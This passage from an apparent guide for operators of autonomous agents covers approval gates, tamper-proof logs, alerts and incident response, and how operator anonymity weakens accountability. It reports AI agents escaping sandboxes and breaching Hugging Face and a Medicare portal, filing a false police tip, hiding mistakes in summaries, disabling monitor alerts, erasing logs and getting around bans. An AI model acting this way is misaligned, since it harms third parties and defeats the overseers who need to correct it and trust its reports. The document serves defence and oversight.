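After 300 clean actions, the harm rate could still be as high as 1%. At 50 actions a day, that would be one harmful action every two days. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 actions are too few to establish that.

The same rule applies to time. If an agent acts at a steady pace, it takes about three clean years to rule out a rate above one harmful action a year. In the invented Hand rule example, an agent published ten posts a week and one in 2,000 did serious harm. Ruling out a rate that high would take 6,000 clean posts, or more than 11 years. Nobody will wait that long, so a clean record can justify removing gates from frequent actions whose worst outcome is minor, but hardly ever from rare actions that could do serious harm.

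The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every harm. If they notice only a share d, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers (d = 13.6%) could pass 300 actions as clean while the harm rate was above 7%. Actions that would have done harm if the reviewer hadn't rejected or rewritten them should also count against the agent.

The bound fails completely when the agent meets a new situation. Suppose the bug-fixing agent has sent 300 harmless replies, all to maintainers who accepted its fixes. Then someone rejects one. The agent has no record of answering a rejection, so n for that situation is zero, and its thank-you notes say little about how it handles a quarrel. Even if 10 of the 300 replies had been to critics, the bound for replies to critics would be about 26%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30%, but it is rough for such small numbers.)

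*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. A change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment would invalidate its certificate.

Before a real dispute occurs, an operator can test the agent in a private copy of the project by sending it 30 invented rejections, some of them rude, and reading its drafts. Even if all 30 drafts are acceptable, the rate of unacceptable ones could still be as high as about 10%, and real arguments may go differently, but this is much better evidence than another 30 thank-you notes. The operator can then remove approval requirements one at a time. The agent might begin by posting routine notes that its tests have passed, with the operator checking a sample, while replies to criticism and anything about a named person still need approval.

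### The Reasonable Agent Standard

*Acting with AI* proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for developers, with four requirements:

- **Constraint verification gates.** Before an action that is irreversible, affects third parties, or has serious financial or legal consequences, the agent describes the action and gets a person's confirmation.
- **Epistemic transparency.** When someone might rely on the agent's advice, the interface shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
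- **Runtime grounding.** The agent regularly checks that it is still doing what the user wanted, for example by having the user renew its permissions.
- **Forensic logging.** Whoever controls the logs keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals.

The third requirement exists because a single permission prompt at set-up is of little use for an agent that acts over weeks. OpenClaw's default timer starts an agent every 30 minutes, or about 1,000 times in three weeks. Someone who clicked "allow" on the first day could not have known what the agent would be replying to three weeks later. The paper also does not accept a general setting as permission for everything that follows. If an agent treats "send replies autonomously" as permission to invent damaging claims about someone, the paper considers the design defective unless it had safeguards such as specific warnings or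 a fresh check with the user.

The standard is attractive partly because a court can check whether a product has these features without having to judge the model's output. But a developer could satisfy the first requirement with an ineffective gate. If it prompted reviewers hundreds of times a day, they would probably approve nearly every request. The paper concedes that users may get used to confirmation gates and calls for experiments. Measuring how many planted bad requests a product's typical users catch would be a better test than checking whether it has a gate.

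Operators can act without waiting for developers to adopt the standard. For example, they can make an agent's permissions expire every week and read its recent log before renewing them.

### Approvals or access limits

Some people think step-by-step approval is the wrong approach altogether. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the writer says he often didn't understand what Claude Code was requesting permission to do. He got annoyed and gave it blanket approval for many common commands. He prefers to give each agent a sandbox containing only what its task needs, let it finish, and review the result.

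Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* supports this view with a test in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 attempts, the agent sent the employee's credentials to an outside address. The instruction came from the user, so a screening model had nothing unusual to detect. Approval prompts would have gone to the employee who had been fooled. Blocking access to the credentials or to the outside address would have prevented the leak every time.

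But access limits can't stop harm that passes through a permitted channel. Anthropic describes an attack on Cowork, its desktop agent, in which the network filter correctly allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service and the attacker used that service to get files out. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise described agents that stayed inside their assigned workspace but did more than anyone had asked.

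Access limits and approval solve different problems, and each works better with the other. Access limits remove most of the actions that would otherwise need approval, leaving few enough for a person to review properly. The *Understanding AI* article still includes an approval step, in which developers review code before it goes live. When an agent's finished product is a message to a stranger, the equivalent step is for a person to approve the message before the agent sends it.

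Anthropic argues in its February study that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The evidence on fatigue supports this. But it doesn't justify removing the approval requirement for public posts, which are few and hard to take back.

A reader of the *Understanding AI* article objected that a capable enough system could break out of its sandbox or persuade people to approve its plans. Anthropic says that Claude models have already escaped a sandbox to complete a task. Operators will have to retest both sandboxing and human approval as models improve.

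### Schulman's self-imposed leash

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a short talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggests that capable AI systems should themselves enforce human oversight by asking a person before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone. He worries that companies run by AI will operate much faster than those run by people, which will create pressure to hand over more and more decisions. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "okay", and the AI might have to teach them the background and even quiz them.

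Schulman calls the idea of requiring approval deeply flawed. He says people would want to remove the requirement because it slows things down. He thinks a more serious problem is that regulators would come under pressure to stop AI from doing work it should be allowed to do. He compares this to the New York subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

For operators, the main advantage is that a model might recognise a risky situation that nobody put on a list, such as an argument turning nasty. Anthropic's February study offers some evidence that models can do this. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though the company cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

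An agent that decides for itself when to ask for approval relies on the same judgement that approval is meant to restrain. The agent that began deleting a researcher's email had been told to confirm first. Operators can welcome a model that asks good questions, but they should still keep an enforced approval step for outward actions.

The quiz may be the more useful half of the proposal because it tests whether the approver has read the request. A full quiz on every bug fix would be excessive, but a lighter version could apply only to posts that name someone. Before approving such a post, the operator would have to type the person's name and what the post claims about them. The matplotlib operator would then have had to type out an accusation of hypocrisy against a volunteer, and might have stopped to check whether it was fair.

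## Monitoring the agent, stopping it and repairing harm

Approval gates stop only the actions the operator thought to gate, and a tired person will sometimes approve a bad one, so some harm will get through. How bad it becomes depends largely on how soon the operator finds out and what they do next.

### What to record

After an incident, the operator needs to work out what the agent did, what it had read beforehand and whether a person had allowed those actions. The operator has to rely on records made while the agent was working. Running the agent again won't settle these questions because, as ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies point out, the same prompt can lead to different actions each time.

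| What to record | For the bug-fixing agent | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Every version of the character file and every message from the operator, with time and author | Whether anyone asked for the action |
| Set-up | Model version, permissions and timers | Whether a change came shortly before the harm |
| Tool calls | Each command or request, with the full text sent and the result | What the agent did, and whether a web page contained planted instructions |
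| Approvals | The exact text shown, the decision, who made it and when | Whether a person saw the harmful text |
| Memory | Each edit to the agent's notes, with the old wording | When an idea first appeared and where it came from |
| Credentials | Each use of a token, and any new account or token | Which access to revoke |

Complete logs soon become too long to read, and the agencies warn that much of their content is repetitive or irrelevant. It makes sense to keep a full transcript for investigations and a much shorter list of the agent's external actions for daily reading.

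The agent's own account of its work is no substitute for either. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some instances of its GPT-5.6 Sol model had written themselves instructions to hide mistakes in the summaries they pass on to their next stretch of work, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026), a Romanian news report. One agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. OpenAI detected such behavior in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol's training and 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra's. An operator who follows an agent through its progress reports or its blog would probably miss such cases.

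### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The six agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that no log be deleted until a person has reviewed the request. OpenClaw's default setup doesn't meet this standard, because it saves transcripts on a disk that the agent can usually edit.

A hobbyist can fix this with a small program, running under a different user account, that copies each entry to a second computer or to online storage. The storage should allow new entries but not changes to old ones, and the agent shouldn't have its password. The program that holds the GitHub token can also keep its own list of what it sent, which the operator can compare with the activity on the agent's GitHub page. If a comment appears on GitHub but not on the list, the agent has found a way around the gate.

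OpenAI found that models in its tests sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. The attempts it observed did not change the logs that its graders and monitors used. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) describes two internal coding tasks during which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring system and switched off some of its alerts. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. A hobbyist should therefore protect alerts as well as logs, by keeping the alert rules, and the phone number or address they use, somewhere the agent cannot edit.

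### Three incidents at AI laboratories

Three incidents from the summer of 2026 suggest that good records are not enough for operators to find out quickly when an agent causes harm, even at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies employ security teams, build the models they run and store enormous numbers of transcripts.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police site |
|---|---|---|---|
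| Operator | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Agent acted | 11–13 July | 19 June | 18 July |
| Operator detected it | 19–20 July | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Operator told those affected | 20 July | 10 September | 7 October |
| Days from first harm to notice | 9 | 83 | 81 |

(The Medicare dates are in Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.)

**Hugging Face** is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July and searched for the test's answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might have. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

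Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity on an internal system led OpenAI's staff to ExploitGym. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

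OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded a shared software service, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

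OpenAI has since changed how it handles alerts. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is also building tools to halt a whole type of test at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

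An internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine failed to get non-public data from an Australian institute. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

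OpenAI discovered the breach almost two months later, during a review of past agent runs that it had begun after the Hugging Face incident. It took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its email went to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why Australia's own systems had also failed to detect the intrusion.

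That September, OpenAI adopted a new incident-reporting framework meant to release information sooner, even before the company has fully established a cause or a remedy.

Anthropic had set its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Late on 18 July, the model filled in the tip form, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. In The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic says it had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

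The police department's filter marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the department called unacceptable. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic ended the automated testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. It is also changing its training to make such behavior less likely, as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports.

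Of the total delay, about 54 of the 83 days in the Medicare case and 72 of the 81 in the Philadelphia case passed before the company knew anything had happened. The companies still had the records they needed, but nobody had looked at the right ones. An operator who deletes logs after 30 days would have lost the evidence in both cases. Keeping logs for at least six months seems sensible, since text takes up little space.

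Anthropic acted faster in an earlier case. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, it began reviewing transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, and it stopped all such tests the same day when it saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the review eventually covered 481 million transcripts. But the earliest incidents it found dated from April, so nobody had noticed them for about three months.

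### Events that should alert a person or pause the agent

An operator can't read everything, so software should detect a few events and either send an alert or stop the agent until someone has reviewed the event.

| Event | A simple way to detect it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint or a request to stop | Any reply that isn't a routine acceptance | Pause and alert |
| A ban, a block or a deleted post | An access refusal, or a post that is no longer there | Pause and alert |
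| A new kind of action | A tool, site or form that doesn't appear in earlier logs | Hold the action and alert |
| A named individual as the subject | Names or user names in a draft or a search | Hold the draft and alert |
| A jump in spending | A day's cost at twice the usual level | Alert, and pause at a fixed cap |
| Repeated failure | The same step failing five times | Pause and alert |
| A change to instructions, permissions or alerts | Comparison with a saved copy | Pause and restore the old version |

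The numbers in the table are only starting points.

A ban should pause the agent, which may otherwise try to get around it. Fortune (2026) describes a German wiki where OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for each other. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI appeared on the site, and the researchers who studied it inferred that staff had noticed and shut the agents down. The deletions were a clear complaint, and an operator watching for deleted posts would have seen them on the first day.

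Repeated failure is a less obvious warning sign, but the evidence for it is good. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. OpenAI found that these tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion the longer they worked. Anthropic describes most of the misbehavior it reported in October as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task. A person should check a bug-fixing agent that has failed at the same step all evening, even if everything it has done so far is harmless.

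An alert for new kinds of action makes up for gaps in the instructions. Any list of prohibitions will leave something out, and Anthropic's left out forms. A rule that holds the first form submission on any new site would have caught the false tip, even if nobody had foreseen that the agent might contact a murder inquiry. An alert on names should cover searches as well as drafts. The matplotlib agent looked up Shambaugh's coding history before it wrote about him, so an alert on that search would have come before there was anything to publish.

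If an alert goes unanswered, the agent should stay paused. OpenAI's responders didn't stop the test on 27 June because they didn't think they had a reason to. The company's new rule requires them to have a reason to let a test continue, which is a sensible rule for a hobbyist too. Too many false alarms would eventually make the operator careless, as too many approval requests do, so the operator should adjust or drop any alert that has never been useful.

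### How often to check

Alerts will miss things, so someone also has to look at the agent's work at regular intervals. If an agent takes r outward actions an hour and someone checks its work every T hours, it can take up to r × T actions before anyone looks. At 2 actions an hour, a daily check allows up to 48, and a check every two hours allows up to 4.

Harm also grows with the time that a bad post stays up. If the agent posts at a steady pace, its posts have been online for T/2 hours on average when the operator checks. In the worst case, where every post is harmful, their total time online is

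rT × T/2 = rT²/2

| Checked every | Actions before a check, at 2 an hour | Total hours online |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 48 | 576 |
| 8 hours | 16 | 64 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 0.25 |

Checking every two hours instead of once a day cuts the number of unseen posts by a factor of 12 and their total time online by a factor of 144.

To choose the interval T, the operator can estimate the largest number of bad actions, N, that they could realistically put right, and keep T at or below N/r. Someone who could withdraw and apologise for four rude comments in an evening should check this agent at least every two hours. Nobody can do that while asleep, so the operator can instead lower r, either by switching off the timers at night or by having software cap the number of outward actions. With a cap of two submissions a week, an operator who checks weekly would have at most two bad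 submissions to put right.

The value of r should be the agent's fastest possible rate, because agents can work in bursts. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 records of the agents' activity over one weekend. If each record is one action and the weekend lasted 48 hours, the agents took about 350 actions an hour, so half-hourly checks would still have allowed about 175 actions between checks. Without an enforced cap, checking as often as a person could manage would not have helped much.

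The calculation also assumes that the person notices the problem at the first check after it occurs. Someone who spots a bad post at only half of their checks will take three times as long to find it on average, 1.5T instead of 0.5T. Reading a short list of outward actions in full is therefore more useful than glancing often at a long log.

Some actions can do serious harm between checks, even when the checks are frequent, so they need an approval gate. During one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it, according to Android Authority. A check every two hours could easily have come too late.

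A closely supervised agent should take no outward actions without approval. The operator uses the regular check to find out whether it has taken any.

### What automated monitors can do

Large operators use other AI models to monitor their agents. In general, a lightweight model screens all activity, a second model reviews whatever the first flags, and a closer investigation determines whether a person needs to be alerted. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes such a system at OpenAI, which also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the first screen clears, to catch anything it misses. For some of its most sensitive work, the company is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

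When OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This result is encouraging, but the test was somewhat favorable to the system because its designers already knew what had happened. A new case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning of its frontier models while it strengthened containment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

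Monitors help only when they are running, and OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on the July tests. Monitors also depend partly on what an agent writes as it works, so a model that leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning is harder to catch. Someone also has to act on an alert, which the on-call staff did not do on 27 June.

Some monitors can act without a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. This order suits an operator who may be asleep, because the classifier blocks the action even if nobody reads the alert until later.

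A hobbyist doesn't need four layers. A few fixed rules in the program that holds the token can count posts, look for names and enforce the spending cap. A second model can read the day's messages and flag anything hostile. The operator should also read a few of the messages that the model didn't flag, for the same reason that OpenAI forwards its 5%.

### What to do after harm

Taking one of these steps too early can destroy evidence or leave the agent free to repeat the harm.

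1. **Stop the agent and revoke its credentials.** Shut down the program and every timer, including jobs that the agent created for itself. A chat message asking it to stop is not enough. Then cancel each token at the service that issued it, since deleting the operator's copy leaves any other copy working. Look for access the agent has created, too. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had made, and on 19 July a different model had regained administrator access with key material left over from earlier activity. After the false tip, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that an authorised person "should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*.

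2. **Preserve the logs.** Copy the transcripts, notes, instruction files and settings before changing or reinstalling anything. Save the harmful post as well, with its address and the time, because the next step will remove it. OpenAI kept the storage of the compromised service when it took it offline on 5 July. This should take minutes, not hours, while the post is still up.

3. **Take the harmful output down.** That includes links to it and copies on other sites. If the operator can't delete something, they should ask the site to do so. The person harmed may want some of the record to stay visible, as Shambaugh did with the matplotlib agent's account, and a short notice can replace the text in that case.

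4. **Tell those affected.** Write to a particular person or security team, say what happened and when, say what is still unknown, and give a way to reply. If nobody answers within a day, try another route. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat in a public inbox, although the company had reason to treat the matter as urgent.

5. **Correct the record.** Deleting a false accusation does not tell people who read it that it was false. The correction should appear where the accusation did, and a person should write it. It may need updating. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice about Hugging Face on 21 July and added to it on 29 July as outside advisers checked its findings.

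6. **Compensate.** Ask what the clean-up cost and offer to pay for it before anyone demands it. The cost is often time. Services Australia's security analysts worked overnight to investigate a flaw that an agent had exploited, and a volunteer maintainer may lose a weekend. An operator who can't repay hours can offer money to the project or do some of the repair work. What the law requires is a separate matter, and a nonprofit has already sued OpenAI over Hugging Face.

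7. **Restart only with a changed set-up.** Find the permission, missing gate or unread alert that let the harm happen, and change it. Then recreate the situation in a private copy and check that the agent can't do the same thing again. Its earlier clean record no longer counts for much, so it should go back on a short leash.

Operators are most tempted to delay the fourth step, notifying the people affected. A short message such as "we think our agent did this, and we are still checking" is usually better than a complete one a month later, because the people affected can often check things the operator can't, and they may need to change passwords or warn others. There is a real argument for waiting, since an early notice may be wrong and can alarm people over nothing. OpenAI used this argument about Medicare. But it had told Hugging Face about its suspicions on the same day it found the first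 evidence, while much was still uncertain, and the two companies quickly established that they were looking at the same incident.

OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows how the last step can go wrong. The company's changes were real but mostly closed the routes the agents had already used. The agents still had impossible tasks, the same shared service and the same tendency to look for other routes, and they found one within a day. After this second failure, OpenAI blocked the test entirely, stopped all work with the model responsible and began approving other work case by case. Even then, it missed a copy of a related model, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

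### What this means for a hobbyist

OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays in noticing problems don't excuse a hobbyist who read none of their agent's output, partly because a hobbyist has far less to read. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through billions of runs. A hobbyist whose agent publishes ten posts a week can read all of them in half an hour.

The laboratories' agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases were also unusual in running without the safeguards that OpenAI puts in its public products. When the company later repeated the ExploitGym tests with its ordinary ChatGPT set-up, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. An agent on a commercial service is probably much less likely to hack into a government portal, but it doesn't need to hack anything to post a false accusation or fill in a form that nobody thought to forbid.

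A hobbyist's main disadvantage is having nobody else on call, so the agent has to pause automatically. It also helps to write down in advance how to stop the program, where to revoke each token and whom to contact at the sites the agent uses. The operator should practise stopping everything once, while the agent runs a harmless task, and time it. If stopping takes an hour, the agent can do another hour's damage after the operator notices a problem.

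This takes little money or skill, and it would have changed the matplotlib case, where the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

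## What anonymity does to accountability

During those six days, Scott Shambaugh had nobody he could ask to switch the agent off. Seven weeks before the attack, another agent had annoyed another programmer, but its operator was easy to find.

On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent emailed Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, to thank him. The agent was part of AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, which had given several agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness." Pike was furious and posted about it. The email included the project's name and web address, and the project publishes transcripts of its agents' work. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) used the transcripts to work out how the agent had found Pike's address in the record of a code change. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied within a day or so.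 He said his team had told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and conceded that the team probably should have done so sooner, when the agents were writing to charities and other organisations.

The harm was minor, and the remedy was only an instruction. But Pike's complaint reached people who could act on it, and outsiders could check what had happened.

### What the affected person loses

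A person harmed by an unknown operator's agent has nobody to ask to stop it and also loses the chance of a proper correction. Shambaugh experienced both a correction and the lack of one in the same week. After Ars Technica retracted its article with the invented quotations, its reporter apologised, and the more than 1,300 people who commented knew whom to blame. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh called this an example of trust and reputation working as they should. Nobody withdrew the agent's accusations, so he had to rebut them himself. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that he cited Brandolini's law, the observation that debunking a false claim takes far more effort than making one.

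The person harmed can't get compensation either, because a court can't make an unknown person pay. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone can watch an anonymous actor "in perfect detail and still have no defendant". It also argues that a bad reputation is no remedy for the person harmed. Even if everyone on GitHub learned to distrust the handle crabby-rathbun, Shambaugh wouldn't get back any of the hours he had spent.

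The affected person also loses evidence about whether the harm was an accident. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before it knew who was responsible, Hugging Face described the July break-in as an attack and said it had reported it to the police. It couldn't tell whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards broken or on a freely downloadable one. After OpenAI identified itself, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies' first accounts differed on how the agents got in, which was a reason to compare their records. OpenAI had been slow to notice and had not been hiding, but the effect on Hugging Face was much the same as if it had been.

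When people don't know who operates an agent, they may blame whichever name they can see. Pike's email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the project. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical break-in by an agent that identifies itself as a version of Claude, and warns that it would be naive to assume Anthropic had instructed it.

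*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) accepts that agents are not inherently more anonymous than humans, since they use many of the same accounts and networks. But the evidence is split between the affected person, who sees what the agent did, and the model provider, which has logs tied to an account but can't easily tell which of its many sessions caused the harm. Investigators can usually combine this evidence for a single incident, with enough time and legal authority. Chocron and colleagues think this won't work for large numbers of incidents, because each one needs its own investigation across several organisations. The police might do that for a break-in at a large company, but probably not for a blog post about a volunteer.

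### Why an anonymous operator has less reason to take care

Anonymity also weakens the operator's reasons to be careful. In the invented Hand rule example, reading all of the agent's posts costs $1,560 a year, and the expected harm without review is $5,200 a year. If review prevents 80% of that harm, or $4,160 a year, it is well worth its cost for society as a whole.

The operator, however, pays for the harm only if someone identifies them. Let q be the chance of that, and assume that an identified operator has to compensate the victim in full. An operator who is certain to be identified saves $4,160 a year in expected compensation by reviewing, so they will pay for review. An operator with a 5% chance of being identified expects to bear only $260 of the $5,200. Review would reduce that by $208, and nobody who cared only about money would spend $1,560 to save $208. Review is worth it to the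 operator when

q × $4,160 > $1,560

which means when q is above 37.5%.

A cheaper precaution is to read only the two posts a week that name a real person, which costs $312 a year. Those posts account for $4,680 of the expected harm, so catching 80% of it prevents $3,744.

| Chance of being identified | Expected compensation without review | Saved by reading all posts (cost $1,560) | Saved by reading posts that name someone (cost $312) |
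|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5,200 | $4,160 | $3,744 |
| 50% | $2,600 | $2,080 | $1,872 |
| 37.5% | $1,950 | $1,560 | $1,404 |
| 10% | $520 | $416 | $374 |
| 5% | $260 | $208 | $187 |

The cheaper precaution is worth it to the operator whenever q is above about 8%. A little anonymity therefore mainly discourages expensive precautions, and anonymity has to be nearly complete before it discourages the cheap ones too.

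In practice, q varies with the kind of harm. Investigators try harder after a serious crime, so an anonymous operator still has some reason to fear being identified if an agent causes a catastrophe. They have less reason to fear it over a false accusation or a volunteer's wasted weekend, which agents can easily produce in large numbers. Shambaugh warned that someone who could once harass a few people by hand could now target thousands with a hundred agents.

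The calculation also leaves out conscience and reputation. Many people would read their agent's posts because they don't want to hurt anyone, whatever the chance of being caught. But even a well-meaning operator learns less when nobody can contact them. Binksmith admitted that people had reacted more negatively than his team had predicted, and he found this out because those people knew where to complain.

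### Could higher damages make up for it?

Courts could in principle correct the incentive by making operators who are caught pay more. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that deterrence ordinarily justifies damages beyond compensation only when a wrongdoer has a significant chance of escaping liability. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc.*, Posner (2003) applied similar reasoning to a motel that knowingly rented out rooms with bedbugs and told its clerks to call the insects ticks. A jury awarded two guests $5,000 each in compensation and $186,000 each in punitive damages. Posner upheld the award, partly because concealment had helped the motel avoid being sued, and wrote that a wrongdoer who is caught half the time should be punished twice as heavily when caught.

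By this rule, an operator with a 5% chance of being identified should pay 20 times the harm. If a post did $20,000 of harm, the operator would pay $400,000, of which $380,000 would be punitive, a ratio of 19 to 1. The US Supreme Court has said few awards much above a single-digit ratio will be constitutional. Posner allowed about 37 to 1 in the bedbug case, but the bites caused little measurable loss, and he thought larger losses reduced the need for heavy punitive damages.

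A smaller multiple would be enough to make review worthwhile here. If damages were 7.5 times the harm, reviewing would save the anonymous operator 0.05 × 7.5 × $4,160 = $1,560, exactly what review costs. The award would be $150,000, with a punitive ratio of 6.5 to 1. But the motel's conduct went well beyond ordinary negligence, and ordinary negligence would not have justified punitive damages under Illinois law. An operator who simply neglected to read some posts might owe only compensation, and a hobbyist might not have $150,000 anyway. Raising the chance of identifying the operator looks more promising than raising the penalty.

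### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Weinstock's comparison of agents to dogs and wolves is part of a framework he is developing with Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the idea draws on medieval English animal law, which regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and had wolves killed.

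| Animal | Danger | Accountable owner | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | New York City's chatbot, which told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips | The owner fixes mistakes and compensates people |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that helps prioritise emergency room patients | Closer regulation, with the owner liable |
| Fox | Low | No | A free model that thousands of developers have copied and changed | Mostly tolerated |
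| Wolf | High | No | Agents that earn money and create more agents, with nobody in charge | Kept away from anything dangerous |

The framework is useful because the right response to an agent depends on both how dangerous it is and whether anyone is accountable for it. Websites can also apply it without waiting for a court. Weinstock suggests a digital "collar" that identifies an agent's owner. In the Harvard Gazette, he gives the examples of a bank whose site blocks any agent without a collar and a shop that lets agents browse but not buy.

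*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibility that an agent keeps operating after its owner dies. Suppose the operator of the bug-fixing agent dies, but the computer stays on and the operator's bank card is still charged for the model. The agent now has no owner, which makes it a fox, or what Weinstock calls a stray. Treating it as one makes sense because there is nobody to deter. GitHub can suspend the account, and the model provider can cut off access once the payments fail. But the agent's collar would still carry the dead operator's name, so collars need to expire unless a living person renews them.

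The same paper also mentions owners who hide behind shell companies. The framework works less well here, because it puts an agent with a hidden owner, such as the matplotlib agent, in the same class as one with no owner. OpenAI owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face, shut them down and could be sued, so they were closer to escaped pit bulls than to wolves. Yet Harvard Magazine likewise treats the break-in as a version of the wolf scenario, because the agents surprised the people who had built them.

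This affects who should pay. Weinstock proposes industry-funded insurance pools and government compensation funds for harm by agents that nobody can trace. A fund would help victims in either case, but it would not make a hidden operator more careful, since q stays at 5%. Operators who thought the fund settled the matter might even find hiding easier to justify. A fund should at least be able to recover its money from any operator who is later found.

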